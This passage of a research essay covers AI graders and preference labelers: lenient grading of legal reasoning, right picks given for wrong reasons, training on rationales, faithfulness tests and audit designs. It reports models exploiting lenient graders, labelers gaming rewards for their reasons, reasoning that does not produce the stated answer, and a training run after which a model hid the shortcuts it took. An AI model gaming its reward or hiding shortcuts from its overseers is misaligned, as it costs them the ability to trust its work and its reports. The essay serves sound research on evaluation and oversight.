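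Some of the gap may come from different standards. The committee cared far more about how candidates applied the law than about who won, and it criticized the models for merely citing provisions already in the case description. GPT-4o apparently gave points for the same citations. Its prompt included a sentence or two on each criterion but no guidance on how many points to deduct for a particular error.

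The comparison covers one case and three judgments, and the grader was released in 2024, so a newer model might do much better. The committee also knew that models had written the judgments, which could have made it harsher, but that probably doesn't explain an average difference of 63 points. Harshness also can't explain why GPT-4o missed the nonexistent articles.

### Why graders may let wrong reasons pass

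One common explanation is that a right answer makes a grader lenient. Mancoridis and Hitzig's results fit this, since the models confirmed that the reasoning was wrong more often when the answer was wrong too (90% against 79%). But a wrong answer is also an extra clue that the reasoning is wrong. In the Polish exam, the result hardly seems to have affected the mark. The committee found GPT-4.1's result flawed, but GPT-4o still gave it 88 points, two fewer than Claude.

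Graders can notice nonsensical reasoning behind a right answer, though a misread paragraph of a procurement statute is much harder to spot. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested graders on pairs of right answers to math and science questions. In one test, they replaced the better answer's reasoning with nonsense, such as an explanation of a pen's price that involved unicorn horns and the square root of a dragon's scale. Among the eight graders that were probability models like Jev, the typical model's probability of preferring that answer fell by 83 percentage points.

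A study could test whether the right answer itself makes a grader more lenient by attaching the same flawed rationale to a right answer and a wrong one, then asking the grader to judge only the rationale. None of these studies did this, so it remains a conjecture that right answers cause the leniency in grading legal reasoning.

There is better evidence that graders treat similar legal concepts as the same. Lawyers who checked LEGIT's graders found that this was the stronger models' main mistake, and GPT-4o's comment about Article 107 looks like another example. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports that a model grader made a related mistake on questions about Korean statutes, accepting generic answers that didn't name the responsible body, such as the Ministry of National Defense.

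However, when the Korean grader disagreed with people, it was usually too strict. It agreed with them on 88.3% of answers and wrongly rejected 10.8%. If both percentages refer to all the answers, it wrongly accepted only about 1%. Many of the wrongly rejected answers were more detailed than the official answer, which the grader treated as complete.

Fluent writing may be a third reason model graders miss wrong reasoning. Karp and colleagues say that some of the judgments looked valid at first even to the committee. GPT-4o mostly criticized GPT-4.1's judgment for its section titles, long sentences and dense paragraphs. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models preferred eloquent answers to more accurate ones and justified the choice by praising the style.

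But fluency can't fully explain GPT-4o's marks in the Polish case. The committee found Bielik's judgment nearly incomprehensible and gave it 3 out of 10 for language, while GPT-4o gave it 8 out of 10 for language and 85 overall. GPT-4o seems to have given high marks to anything that looked roughly like a judgment, even if it was badly written.

The effect of style on graders has also changed. Lukassen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo favored answers padded with redundant sentences, while five models from 2026 marked them down. Emotional language still affected the newer models. For the typical probability model, rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone cut accuracy from 99% to 42%. The drop may not be entirely due to mistakes, because the other answer was also correct, just less clear, and an angry rewrite can be unclear too.

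A simpler explanation is that the grader doesn't know the law well enough. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) argues that a model that can't tell whether an answer is right is unlikely to judge the reasoning behind it well, because that requires checking many intermediate steps. The European Court study offers some support, since Raina and colleagues found that model graders were too generous about necessity, the hardest step of the test.

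Sometimes a grader is lenient because of its instructions. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark for graders of math and engineering solutions, includes right answers with flawed derivations. Under PRIME's prompt, the grader must apply a "presumption of correctness" and pass the reasoning unless it finds a fundamental error. GPT-4o could have followed that instruction and still passed a judgment whose main defect it classified as minor.

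### What might help

Few researchers have measured how much any remedy improves the grading of legal reasoning. Results from mathematics don't carry over easily, because it's harder to reach a right answer by accident in math than in law. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found very few right answers with invalid reasoning on 500 math problems, but many when models had to pick the better of two outputs. A legal verdict is also often a choice between two options.

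Even in math, the problem grows when a model gets many attempts. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a small model trained only on final answers. As it was given more attempts at competition problems, up to 64, it reached the right answer on more of them, but the gains largely leveled off when only solutions with correct reasoning counted.

*CLAW* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 254 cases that China's Supreme People's Court had published as guidance. The model grader received the court's reasoning and a rubric written with legal experts. On a subset of 20 cases, its marks correlated at 0.82 with those of three legal experts, whose own marks correlated at 0.96 with one another.

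A model's marks can correlate well with human marks and still be too lenient, because correlation doesn't measure leniency. In the Polish exam, GPT-4o's totals had a correlation of 0.80 with the committee's, about the same as in the Chinese study, even though GPT-4o's marks were far too high. The Polish figure comes from only three judgments, so it means little except as a warning. GPT-4o also had a reference analysis, so having one is clearly not enough to prevent lenient marking.

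Xu and colleagues' rubric scores reasoning separately from presentation. The models scored between 8.9 and 19.0 out of 20 for reasoning, while most scored above 18 for structure and clarity. A single overall mark could have hidden much of the difference in reasoning because most presentation scores were high.

In Ana's case, a grader could check separately which threshold the rationale uses, whether it compares Ana's claim with that threshold, and whether it states the parties' citizenship correctly. The wrong $100,000 threshold would then be much harder to overlook.

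Karp and colleagues used narrow questions for the formal part of the Polish cases, such as when the company filed its appeal and how much it paid. On 101 cases, GPT-4.1 answered about 98% of them correctly, although the judgment it wrote for the exam received no points for legal provisions. Answering these questions requires identifying facts, not assessing someone's reasoning. Some are also easy to get right by default, since only 4% of the appeals were late.

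Splitting a vague question into parts may not help. Lukassen and colleagues had their probability models judge six general qualities, such as helpfulness and accuracy, one at a time instead of together. Average bias rose slightly in six of the eight models, stayed the same in one and fell in one. Questions about the conditions of a legal rule are more specific, so they might work better, but this experiment didn't test them.

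*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) splits verification into two steps. One component lists as many possible errors as it can, and another checks whether each is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The idea is that judging one alleged error is easier than judging a whole solution. In the Polish example, the second step would have mattered more, because GPT-4o had found Bielik's mistake but misjudged how serious it was.

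A grader could read only the reasoning and say what conclusion follows, so that the verdict can't sway it. This should expose a skipped condition or an invalid inference, because the remaining text wouldn't support any conclusion. It wouldn't expose the incorrect $100,000 threshold, since "no jurisdiction" does follow from that rule.

The nearest measurement comes from medicine. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), a model that had wrongly answered questions about medical images tried again without seeing its first answers. It corrected only 125 of 1,503 errors (8.3%) and repeated the same error in about three quarters of the cases, so seeing the earlier answer was evidently not the main problem. The experiment covered only wrong answers, though, and seeing a right verdict might influence a grader more.

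LEXam uses three models as graders and takes the lowest mark, which offsets some of their leniency. In mathematics, *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a system that checks each solution to an olympiad problem five times and accepts it only if it passes every time. According to the paper, the checker seldom missed a critical error but sometimes reported errors that weren't critical.

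How much repeated checking helps depends on why the grader misses errors. If each check has an independent 28% chance of missing a flaw, all five will miss it only 0.2% of the time. But if the grader always misses a fifth of flaws and has a 90% chance of catching each of the others on any check, one check still misses 28% of flaws overall, and five still miss 20%. Extra checks also increase the amount of sound work that fails, for the same reason that long rationales often failed in the civil procedure study.

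Using different models as graders doesn't necessarily make their errors independent. Lukassen and colleagues found that irrelevant cues, such as a claim about what most people prefer, misled probability models and ordinary language models on largely the same items (a correlation of 0.95). Different graders could likewise misunderstand the law in the same way.

When a rule's conditions are precise, a program can apply them as a formal check. Karp and colleagues had a model extract the dates from each case, then used code to calculate the appeal deadline. The fluency of the text doesn't affect such a calculation, but the result depends on the model extracting the right facts.

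A checking program also checks only what it receives. In an example from *Grading the Graders* (2026), the right answers to a math problem are 0 and 2. A system proposed only 2, and the checker passed it because 2 is a solution. The checker caught the omission only after the researchers had it compare the complete sets of solutions. In law, a program would similarly have to compare the rationale with a full list of required conditions. Otherwise it would pass a rationale for a $90,000 claim that mentions the parties' citizenship but not the amount.

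Vague conditions are harder to encode. A program can compare $60,000 with $75,000, but it can't decide whether Marla's plans amount to an intention to stay in Colorado.

An exact checker can also help test a model grader. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses simple access rules, such as one that lets any matching prohibition override a permission, so that a program can determine which reasons are valid. When the researchers trained a small model against graders with different biases, it learned to exploit the lenient ones, while strict ones only weakened the training signal. They recommend measuring a grader's errors on test cases before training against it, and preferring a grader that is too strict to one that is too lenient. The one language model they used as a grader in training had passed such a test. Most of the measurements come from one kind of task, and nobody has shown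 that a grader that passes on access rules would also catch a misread statute.

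## What an AI labeler's rationale can be trusted for

In most methods, the model is trained only on the AI labeler's picks, not its reasons, so a bad reason behind a right pick does the model no direct harm. It can still be a warning, because a labeler that misreads a principle will probably pick wrongly on some other comparison.

How much a labeler's reasons matter depends on how people use them. In recent experiments, labelers with nearly equal accuracy differed widely in how sound their reasons were, and training a labeler only on its picks often made its reasons worse.

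### From a written principle to a label

Suppose the labeler must apply the principle "Do not reveal private information unless the person has already published it" and pick the more helpful response when both comply. A user asks for the phone number of Dana, a city councillor who lists it on her website.

1. The model in training writes two responses. One gives the number and the other declines.
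2. The labeler receives the request, both responses, the principle and the fact that the number is on Dana's website.
3. It writes a rationale. A sound one would say that a phone number is private information but Dana has published hers, so both responses comply and the one with the number is more helpful.
4. It picks the response with the number.
5. The training program makes the model more likely to write responses like the one picked, either directly or through a second model that learns to predict the picks.

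A labeler could also make the right pick by reasoning that Dana is a public figure and public figures have no claim to privacy. The principle contains no such exception, but the pick is the same, so the model being trained learns the same thing from this comparison.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic popularized this kind of training in *Constitutional AI* (2022). For each comparison, they drew one of 16 principles at random and asked a model which of two responses fit it better, sometimes having it reason step by step first. They trained a preference model on the probabilities this labeler gave the two responses, and the labeler's reasoning affected the training only through those probabilities. Reasoning made the labeler so confident that they limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%. In an earlier stage, the model criticized and rewrote its own responses, and they trained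 it on the rewritten responses but not on the criticism.

Most newer methods still pass only the labeler's choice to the model in training. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a labeler compare each of the model's responses with one from another model. The model earned +1 if the labeler preferred its response and −1 otherwise.

What has changed is that researchers now use the written reasons to train the labeler itself, which they usually call a generative reward model. They do this in several ways:

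- Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, split people's explanations into separate reasons and reward the labeler for giving the same ones.
- *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* adds a bonus when the main points of the labeler's critique match a person's.
- Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RightDiff*, have the labeler list the differences between two responses, turn the important ones into a rubric, and compare the responses on each criterion before it picks. They reward it for finding the differences that a reference analysis found.
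- Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, need no reference explanation. They collect rationales that reach the same right pick, score them, and train the labeler to prefer the better ones.

These studies mostly concern general quality, such as which of two answers is more accurate or follows instructions better. They test labelers against people's preferences, so they are only indirect evidence about a labeler that applies a constitution.

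### The case for checking only the labels

If training uses only the picks and discards the rationales, two AI labelers that make the same pick on every comparison will produce the same model, even if one gives impeccable reasons and the other gives nonsense.

Many errors in a rationale are also harmless. GPT-3.5 misunderstood diversity in the case of Sophia and Ava, but it had another, sufficient reason for its verdict. A developer who paid to correct such errors would get the same labels.

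Checking reasons is also slow. Graders in the civil procedure study needed 30 to 60 minutes for each rationale, enough time to check many picks. Experts often disagree about reasons even when they agree about the result. On this view, a developer with a limited budget should buy more and harder comparisons with reliable answers, and measure accuracy on those. Appellate courts take a similar approach and uphold a right result even when the lower court reached it for a wrong reason.

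This argument holds for two labelers that agree on *every* comparison. In practice, a developer checks only a sample, and the labeler then judges many comparisons that nobody else checks.

### The case for checking the reasons

For Dana's principle, the right test is whether the person has published the information, and the wrong one is whether the person is a public figure. Suppose the two tests give the same pick in 95% of comparisons, a figure invented for illustration. Each comparison has only two responses, so a labeler that uses the wrong test scores 95% but picks the wrong response every time the tests disagree.

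Another labeler might use the right test but make careless mistakes 5% of the time. Its accuracy is the same, but its mistakes are scattered, so a model trained on many labels can partly average them out. The mistakes of the labeler with the wrong test are systematic. In 100,000 comparisons, it produces about 5,000 wrong labels, from which the trained model learns to give out councillors' unpublished numbers and to withhold numbers that private people have published.

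The 95% accuracy also holds only while the mix of comparisons stays the same. The labeler's accuracy is 1 − *d*, where *d* is the share of comparisons on which the tests disagree. If users start asking mostly about public figures' unpublished details and *d* rises to 30%, this labeler's accuracy drops to 70%, while the careless labeler's stays at 95%.

A model in training can raise *d* by itself. In an example from Lai and colleagues, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. One response is sympathetic and happens to use bullet points, while the other lectures the user about the amygdala. The labeler rightly picks the sympathetic response but gives the bullet points as its reason. If bullet points are actually why it picks responses, the model will learn to write more of them, and more comparisons will be between a list with little substance and a good paragraph.

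Something like this may have happened in the main experiment, which compared two labelers, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. Their accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks, but RRM-32B's reasons failed to match the reference reasons much more often than Qwen3-14B's did. Each labeler was then used to train a copy of the same small model. Both copies earned rising rewards, but the copy trained with Qwen3-14B improved on outside tests, while the other's performance collapsed.

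That is one pair of labelers, which also differ in size and training. More broadly, Lai and colleagues report that on one benchmark, HelpSteer3, the share of comparisons with both a right pick and a matching rationale correlated at 0.95 with the trained model's average score, compared with 0.37 for accuracy alone.

Much of this contrast comes from RRM-32B. For the six Qwen labelers whose results the paper lists in full, the correlations are about 0.90 for reasons and 0.81 for accuracy. With so few labelers, that difference is far too small to show that reasons predict training results better than accuracy does.

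The other argument for checking rationales is that people read them. A developer who wants to know how a labeler interprets an exception will look at its rationales, and a wrong rationale for a correct pick can mislead the developer about the rest of the labeler's work.

### How the use of a rationale changes what an error costs

Each side is right about some uses of a rationale.

| What people do with the rationale | What a bad reason behind a right pick can do |
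|---|---|
| Discard it and keep the pick | No harm on this comparison, but it may foreshadow wrong picks on others |
| Train the labeler on it | Teach the labeler the bad reason |
| Use it as feedback for rewriting a response | Lead to a worse response, because the rewrite follows the reason |
| Read it to learn how the labeler interprets the principle | Expose a misreading if the rationale is faithful, or mislead the reader if it isn't |
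| Give it to someone whose request a model refused | Send that person to fix the wrong thing |

The last use can go wrong even if the reason is true. Suppose Ana and Ben were both citizens of Oregon and Ana asked for $60,000. "Your claim is too small" would be a true reason for dismissing her case, but asking for $90,000 wouldn't help her, because she and Ben would still be citizens of the same state. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) studies explanations of this kind by checking whether changing the facts they name would reverse the refusal.

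### How often labelers pick rightly for a wrong reason

Lai and colleagues measure "spurious correctness", calculated with the same formula as the flawed share. A rationale fails if it doesn't identify the decisive reasons in a reference rationale. All figures below are percentages.

| Labeler | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Flawed share, HelpSteer3 | Flawed share, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 78.1 | 5.6 | 1.7 |
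| GPT-5 (thinking) | 76.0 | 11.7 | 3.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 79.9 | 12.5 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 77.5 | 29.5 | 18.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5 | 37.9 | 16.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 40.0 | 20.1 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 59.0 | 36.7 |

Accuracy on HelpSteer3 varies by less than six points across the models, while the flawed share varies by more than 50 points. These models are no longer the latest, and the stronger ones generally did better, so current labelers may have lower flawed shares.

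The exact scores are uncertain because Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference rationales and graded every labeler's rationales against them, including its own, which may explain some of its lead. For HelpSteer3, it combined comments from several people, but for RewardBench 2 it was given only the correct choice and had to write a justification. A labeler's rationale counts as flawed if it gives a valid reason that differs from the reference. Lai and colleagues think this rarely matters, because the strongest models mostly agree with the references. But that agreement could also arise because strong models tend to give the same kinds of reasons.

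Lai and colleagues compared Gemini's grades with people's on 53 rationales, all from Qwen3-14B, and reported an F1 score of 0.90. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* also used HelpSteer3 but compared critiques with people's own comments. It puts Gemini-2.5-Pro's rate of flawed reasoning at 26%, while Lai and colleagues put it at 12%, so the choice of measure can apparently double the result.

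An AI labeler can choose the same response as a human expert without giving the same reasons. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user wanted ads of up to 100 characters for a game called "Tips". According to the expert, response A left out the name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, while response B was short enough but omitted the idea of playing in advance. The expert preferred B, and so did OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini. o3 gave three of the expert's four reasons, but o3-mini gave none. It praised B's emojis and its heading, which described the ads as "Under 100 Characters", without checking their length. o3-mini might therefore have chosen a response with the same heading even if its ads were too long.

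### Keeping only the rationales with right picks

Developers often train a labeler on rationales that another model wrote, after deleting those with wrong picks. Chen and colleagues do this and also check that the rationales quote the responses accurately. Deleting the rationales with wrong picks removes less bad reasoning than one might expect.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 rationales are sound and always lead to the right pick, while the other 40 are flawed and lead to it half the time. The filter keeps all 60 sound rationales and 20 flawed ones, so 25% of the 80 it keeps are flawed.

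In general, if a share *f* of rationales is flawed and those are right with probability *g*, the flawed share after filtering is

$$\frac{fg}{(1-f)+fg}$$

The filter works worst on the flaws that are hardest to notice. If 40 of 100 rationales all used the wrong test about public figures, and that test gave the right pick 95% of the time, the filter would keep 38 of them along with the 60 sound ones, and the flawed share would fall only from 40% to 39%. If a labeler were then trained on the surviving rationales, more than a third of its examples would use the wrong test and still reach the right pick.

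### What training on reasons changed

When the reward depends only on the pick, a correct pick earns the same whether its rationale is sound or flawed. Several groups compared this reward with one that also depends on the rationale. Each cell below gives accuracy, then the flawed share, on comparisons from HelpSteer3.

| Labeler | Before | Rewarded for picks | Rewarded for picks and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
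| Lai and colleagues, 8B | 72.9 / 45.8 | 72.9 / 44.6 | 73.1 / 34.6 |
| Lai and colleagues, 14B | 74.1 / 40.0 | 75.5 / 46.9 | 76.3 / 29.2 |
| Chen and colleagues, 8B | 74.5 / 10.8 | 75.1 / 22.5 | 77.7 / 4.6 |

Chen and colleagues' figures start lower partly because their labeler had already learned from filtered demonstrations. They also use a different reference and selection of comparisons, so the direction of change is more informative than the level. Rewarding only the picks raised the flawed share in two of the three cases while accuracy rose slightly, but rewarding the reasons as well lowered the flawed share in all three.

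Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured the share of people's reasons that a labeler also gave. The share fell from 25% to 21% when they rewarded only the labeler's picks, and rose to 37% when they also rewarded its reasons. Rewarding only the picks also increased the proportion of the labeler's reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other, from 18% to 62%. The researchers think the labeler stopped checking carefully because easier cues earned almost the same reward.

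Some of the improvement comes from training on what is later measured, since the training reward and the final measure both count matches with reference reasons. On creative writing, where different people had written the reasons, the gain over the untrained labeler was only 1.4 points. The labeler's picks also improved. On JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons that is scored without reference to anyone's reasons, accuracy was 82.0% with the combined reward and 75.7% with the reward for picks alone.

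Chen and colleagues found evidence that a labeler's reasons are related to how it handles unfamiliar comparisons. Rewarding only the picks raised their labeler's accuracy on RewardBench from 84.2% to 85.4%. But it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 71.8% on RM-Bench, which includes misleading differences in style. When they rewarded the reasons too, the labeler scored 86.1% on RewardBench and 76.1% on RM-Bench. A developer who checked only RewardBench would have thought that rewarding only the picks was working.

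Better reasons also seem to help the models that these labelers train, though the evidence is weaker. In Lai and colleagues' experiment, the two 8B labelers in the last two columns had nearly the same accuracy, and neither passed its reasons to the model it trained. The model trained by the labeler with better reasons averaged 59.7 over eight benchmarks, and the other averaged 57.6. The higher-scoring model did worse on two of the eight, including one on following instructions, so some of the difference could be luck. If the difference is real, it must come from the labelers picking differently among the responses they judged during training.

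Labelers also learned to raise the score for their reasons without reasoning better. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the labeler's picks began to contradict them. When Chen and colleagues set no limit on how many claims counted, their labeler listed 8.1 differences per comparison instead of 3.3. Both groups therefore multiply the score for reasons by the score for the pick, so a wrong pick scores zero. They also let each claim match at most one reference reason.

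Sun and colleagues avoid references by asking whether the verified parts of a rationale are enough to justify the pick. For code and science questions, their policy weights correctness at 40%, following instructions at 25%, completeness at 20% and clarity at 15%. Suppose a rationale establishes only that response A is more correct. Response B could still be better on everything else, so in the worst case A's balance is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20, and the rationale doesn't justify picking A. If it also establishes that A follows the instructions better, the worst case is 0.65 − 0.35 = +0.30, and the rationale justifies picking A.

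This would catch the equivalent of a model that finds federal jurisdiction after checking only the parties' citizenship. Sun and colleagues then trained a labeler on about 3,000 pairs of rationales, in addition to ordinary training on picks. Both rationales in each pair had the same right pick, so an answer key alone couldn't have supplied this training. The share of RM-Bench comparisons that the labeler got right in both orders of the responses rose from 46.7% to 52.9%.

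### Whether the reasons produced the pick

A sound rationale predicts a labeler's future picks only if it at least partly reflects how the labeler makes them. Han, Lee and Do (*RFEval*, 2026) tested this kind of faithfulness in twelve open-weight reasoning models on 7,186 problems, including 1,082 multiple-choice questions about law.

A model first answered a question normally. It then received the same question with flawed reasoning for a particular wrong answer planted at the start of its own reasoning, and continued from there. The model counted as faithful if each of its outputs was coherent, with any change of position explained, and if the planted text changed either its later reasoning or its answer.

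A typical failure is a silent correction. The model's written reasoning follows the planted error to answer B, but the model then answers A without saying why. The answer may be right, but the written reasoning can't have produced it.

The models were unfaithful in 49.7% of the cases. Of the seven tasks, they were most faithful in law (70.2%) and least faithful in code (24.2%) and mathematics (28.1%). Even in law, faithfulness ranged from 39.6% for gpt-oss-120b to 91.0% for a version of Qwen-32B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

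Han, Lee and Do suggest that law allows several defensible lines of argument, so a model can follow a new one without contradicting itself. Their definition may also contribute, because as written it counts a model as failing if the model openly points out the planted error and returns to its original answer, since neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed. Correcting the error is good behavior, and it is probably more common in mathematics, where errors are easier to prove. The 70% for law may therefore partly reflect how readily models accept a bad legal argument.

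Accuracy was a poor guide to faithfulness, with a correlation of only 0.09 (plausible range −0.14 to 0.31) after accounting for model and task differences. Training mattered more. In two model families, adding reinforcement learning after training on worked examples lowered faithfulness, from 60.1% to 46.3% in one and from 61.4% to 50.9% in the other. The researchers point out that such reinforcement learning usually rewards the format and the final answer, not whether the reasoning leads to that answer.

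These models answered questions rather than comparing responses, as a labeler does. In a test closer to a labeler's job, Sun and colleagues edited one of two responses so that an important issue changed, then checked whether the rationale changed with it. Before they trained it, a labeler built on Llama 3.1 updated its assessment in 64.5% of 1,000 edited pairs and repeated a claim that was no longer true in 34.0%. After training, the figures were 88.9% and 11.1%.

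That makes the rationales more useful to a reader, since they now describe the responses being compared. But Sun and colleagues say this doesn't show that the rationales reflect how the labeler decides. The labeler could write an accurate comparison and still pick a response by its length. Sadhu and colleagues tested the decision process more directly by swapping legal authorities and checking whether the verdict changed.

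### The risk of penalizing what a model writes

Training on rationales can also change what a model discloses without changing what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning.

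Something similar could happen to a labeler. Suppose a developer penalizes rationales that mention bullet points. The labeler might stop favoring responses with bullet points, or it might keep favoring them and write about clarity instead. In the second case, its picks would stay the same, but readers could no longer see the problem in its rationales.

The comparison is limited because Google's penalty applied to working notes in which a model might reveal a shortcut, while the labeler studies reward reasons that match the evidence and give nothing for a wrong pick. A labeler has less to gain from hiding its reasons if honest checking earns more reward. The higher accuracy on JudgeBench and RM-Bench suggests that the training improved how those labelers decide, not just their prose.

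Still, once a developer has trained a labeler on rationales, good-looking rationales are weaker evidence than before. The developer needs a test that the labeler can't pass by writing better reasons, such as checking whether its picks change when the relevant facts change.

### From statutes to vaguer principles

Diversity jurisdiction has two conditions and a threshold in dollars, while a labeler's principle may be just to choose the response that is "less harmful" or "more respectful". It isn't clear whether anyone has measured how well a model's performance on that kind of legal rule predicts its performance on such broad principles.

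Some of the legal results should carry over because they come from logic, not from anything specific to law. A principle with several conditions or exceptions hides errors just as a statute does. Lucky guesses are also more likely with two responses than with the four or five options in the civil procedure questions. If the flawed rationales in the filtering example had been right only a quarter of the time, the flawed share after filtering would have been 14% instead of 25%.

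The rates probably don't carry over to AI labelers, because with a vague principle it is often unclear whether a reason is wrong. The Thai examiners disagreed sharply about answers that left out one exception, even though they had a statute and a model answer. Two people who both prefer a response because it is "more respectful" may have different and equally good reasons.

Every labeler that Lai and colleagues tested had a smaller share of flawed rationales on RewardBench 2, where more of the comparisons have a checkable answer, than on HelpSteer3. Vaguer standards may lead to worse reasoning, or they may just allow more good reasons that don't match the reference.

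Developers can make a vague principle more like a statute by splitting it into weighted criteria, as Sun and colleagues do. This makes the rationale easier to check, but it also moves part of the judgment into the weights. A labeler could apply the weights perfectly and still miss the principle's purpose. Weighing one interest against another will probably be the hardest part, as it was for GPT-5.4 in the European Court cases.

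Models' tendency to rely on false legal authority may be a worse problem for labelers. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested models on legal and medical questions accompanied by misleading reference texts. Although the prompt allowed the models to ignore a text that seemed wrong, they still relied on false authority too readily, especially in law, and larger models were more prone to this. A labeler also receives its principle as an authority in the prompt. If the developer's wording is wrong or out of date, the labeler may follow it faithfully and write a convincing rationale for the wrong pick.

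### What an auditor should check

The most useful cases differ in only one condition. For Dana's principle, an auditor can vary either whether the person is a public figure or whether they have published the number, and keep everything else the same.

| Person | Published the number? | Right pick | Pick if the test is "public figure" | Pick if the test is "never reveal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor | Yes | Gives it | Gives it | Declines |
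| Councillor | No | Declines | Gives it | Declines |
| Private citizen | Yes | Gives it | Declines | Declines |
| Private citizen | No | Declines | Declines | Declines |

Each wrong test fails two of the four cases. In a random sample of 100 comparisons, a test that is wrong 5% of the time would produce about five errors, which could easily be mistaken for random ones. In the four cases, its errors form a pattern that the auditor can see without trusting anything the labeler writes. The rationales can then help explain the pattern. An auditor should use several versions of each case, because a labeler can also make random errors.

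Molfetta and colleagues varied the dates on which a legal text applied, its scope and exceptions, and its rank relative to other texts. Tests with a constitution could also vary similar conditions, such as whether one principle overrides another or applies only to some users.

People should also grade a random sample of the rationales behind right picks, since checking picks against an answer key won't reveal flaws in those rationales. The sample needs to be fairly large. If people find flaws in 5 of 20, the true share of flawed rationales could plausibly be from about 11% to 47%. If they find flaws in 25 of 100, the range is about 18% to 34%.

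*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) has grading instructions that an auditor could adapt. Graders assess only the rationales for correct picks, and pass a rationale only if it names a specific, substantive strength or weakness. A rationale that just says "Answer A is more complete" or praises formatting fails. This would catch conclusory rationales, but it would pass one that names a real difference and misstates the principle. So before reading the rationale, the grader should also write down which condition of the principle decides the comparison.

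Model graders can do better when asked a more specific question. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, three model judges rated explanations of refusals that had more than one cause. When asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings barely separated explanations that would help the person from those that wouldn't, scoring 0.56 to 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One of the judges, Luna, scored 0.96 when asked whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would reverse the refusal. An auditor could likewise ask whether the labeler's pick would change if the fact in its rationale were different.

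The third check is whether the picks survive changes that shouldn't matter. The simplest such change is to swap the order of the responses. Before training, Sun and colleagues' Qwen3-8B labeler made the same pick after a swap in only 67.9% of comparisons. It was right on 65.2% of comparisons in the original order but on only 53.6% in both orders. The position of the responses must have decided some of its picks, whatever reasons it gave. An auditor can also reword the principle, relabel the options or ask which response is worse, which resembles a change Molfetta and colleagues made to their legal questions.

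Passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it, because a labeler that always uses the "public figure" test will give the same wrong pick under every rewording. It is also weak evidence that a rationale supports its own pick. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) looked at verdicts on which model judges disagreed with people and found that about 66% of the rationales still supported the judge's verdict. Those rationales also covered less of people's reasoning than the ones behind right verdicts did, but an auditor would need people's reasons for comparison to see that.
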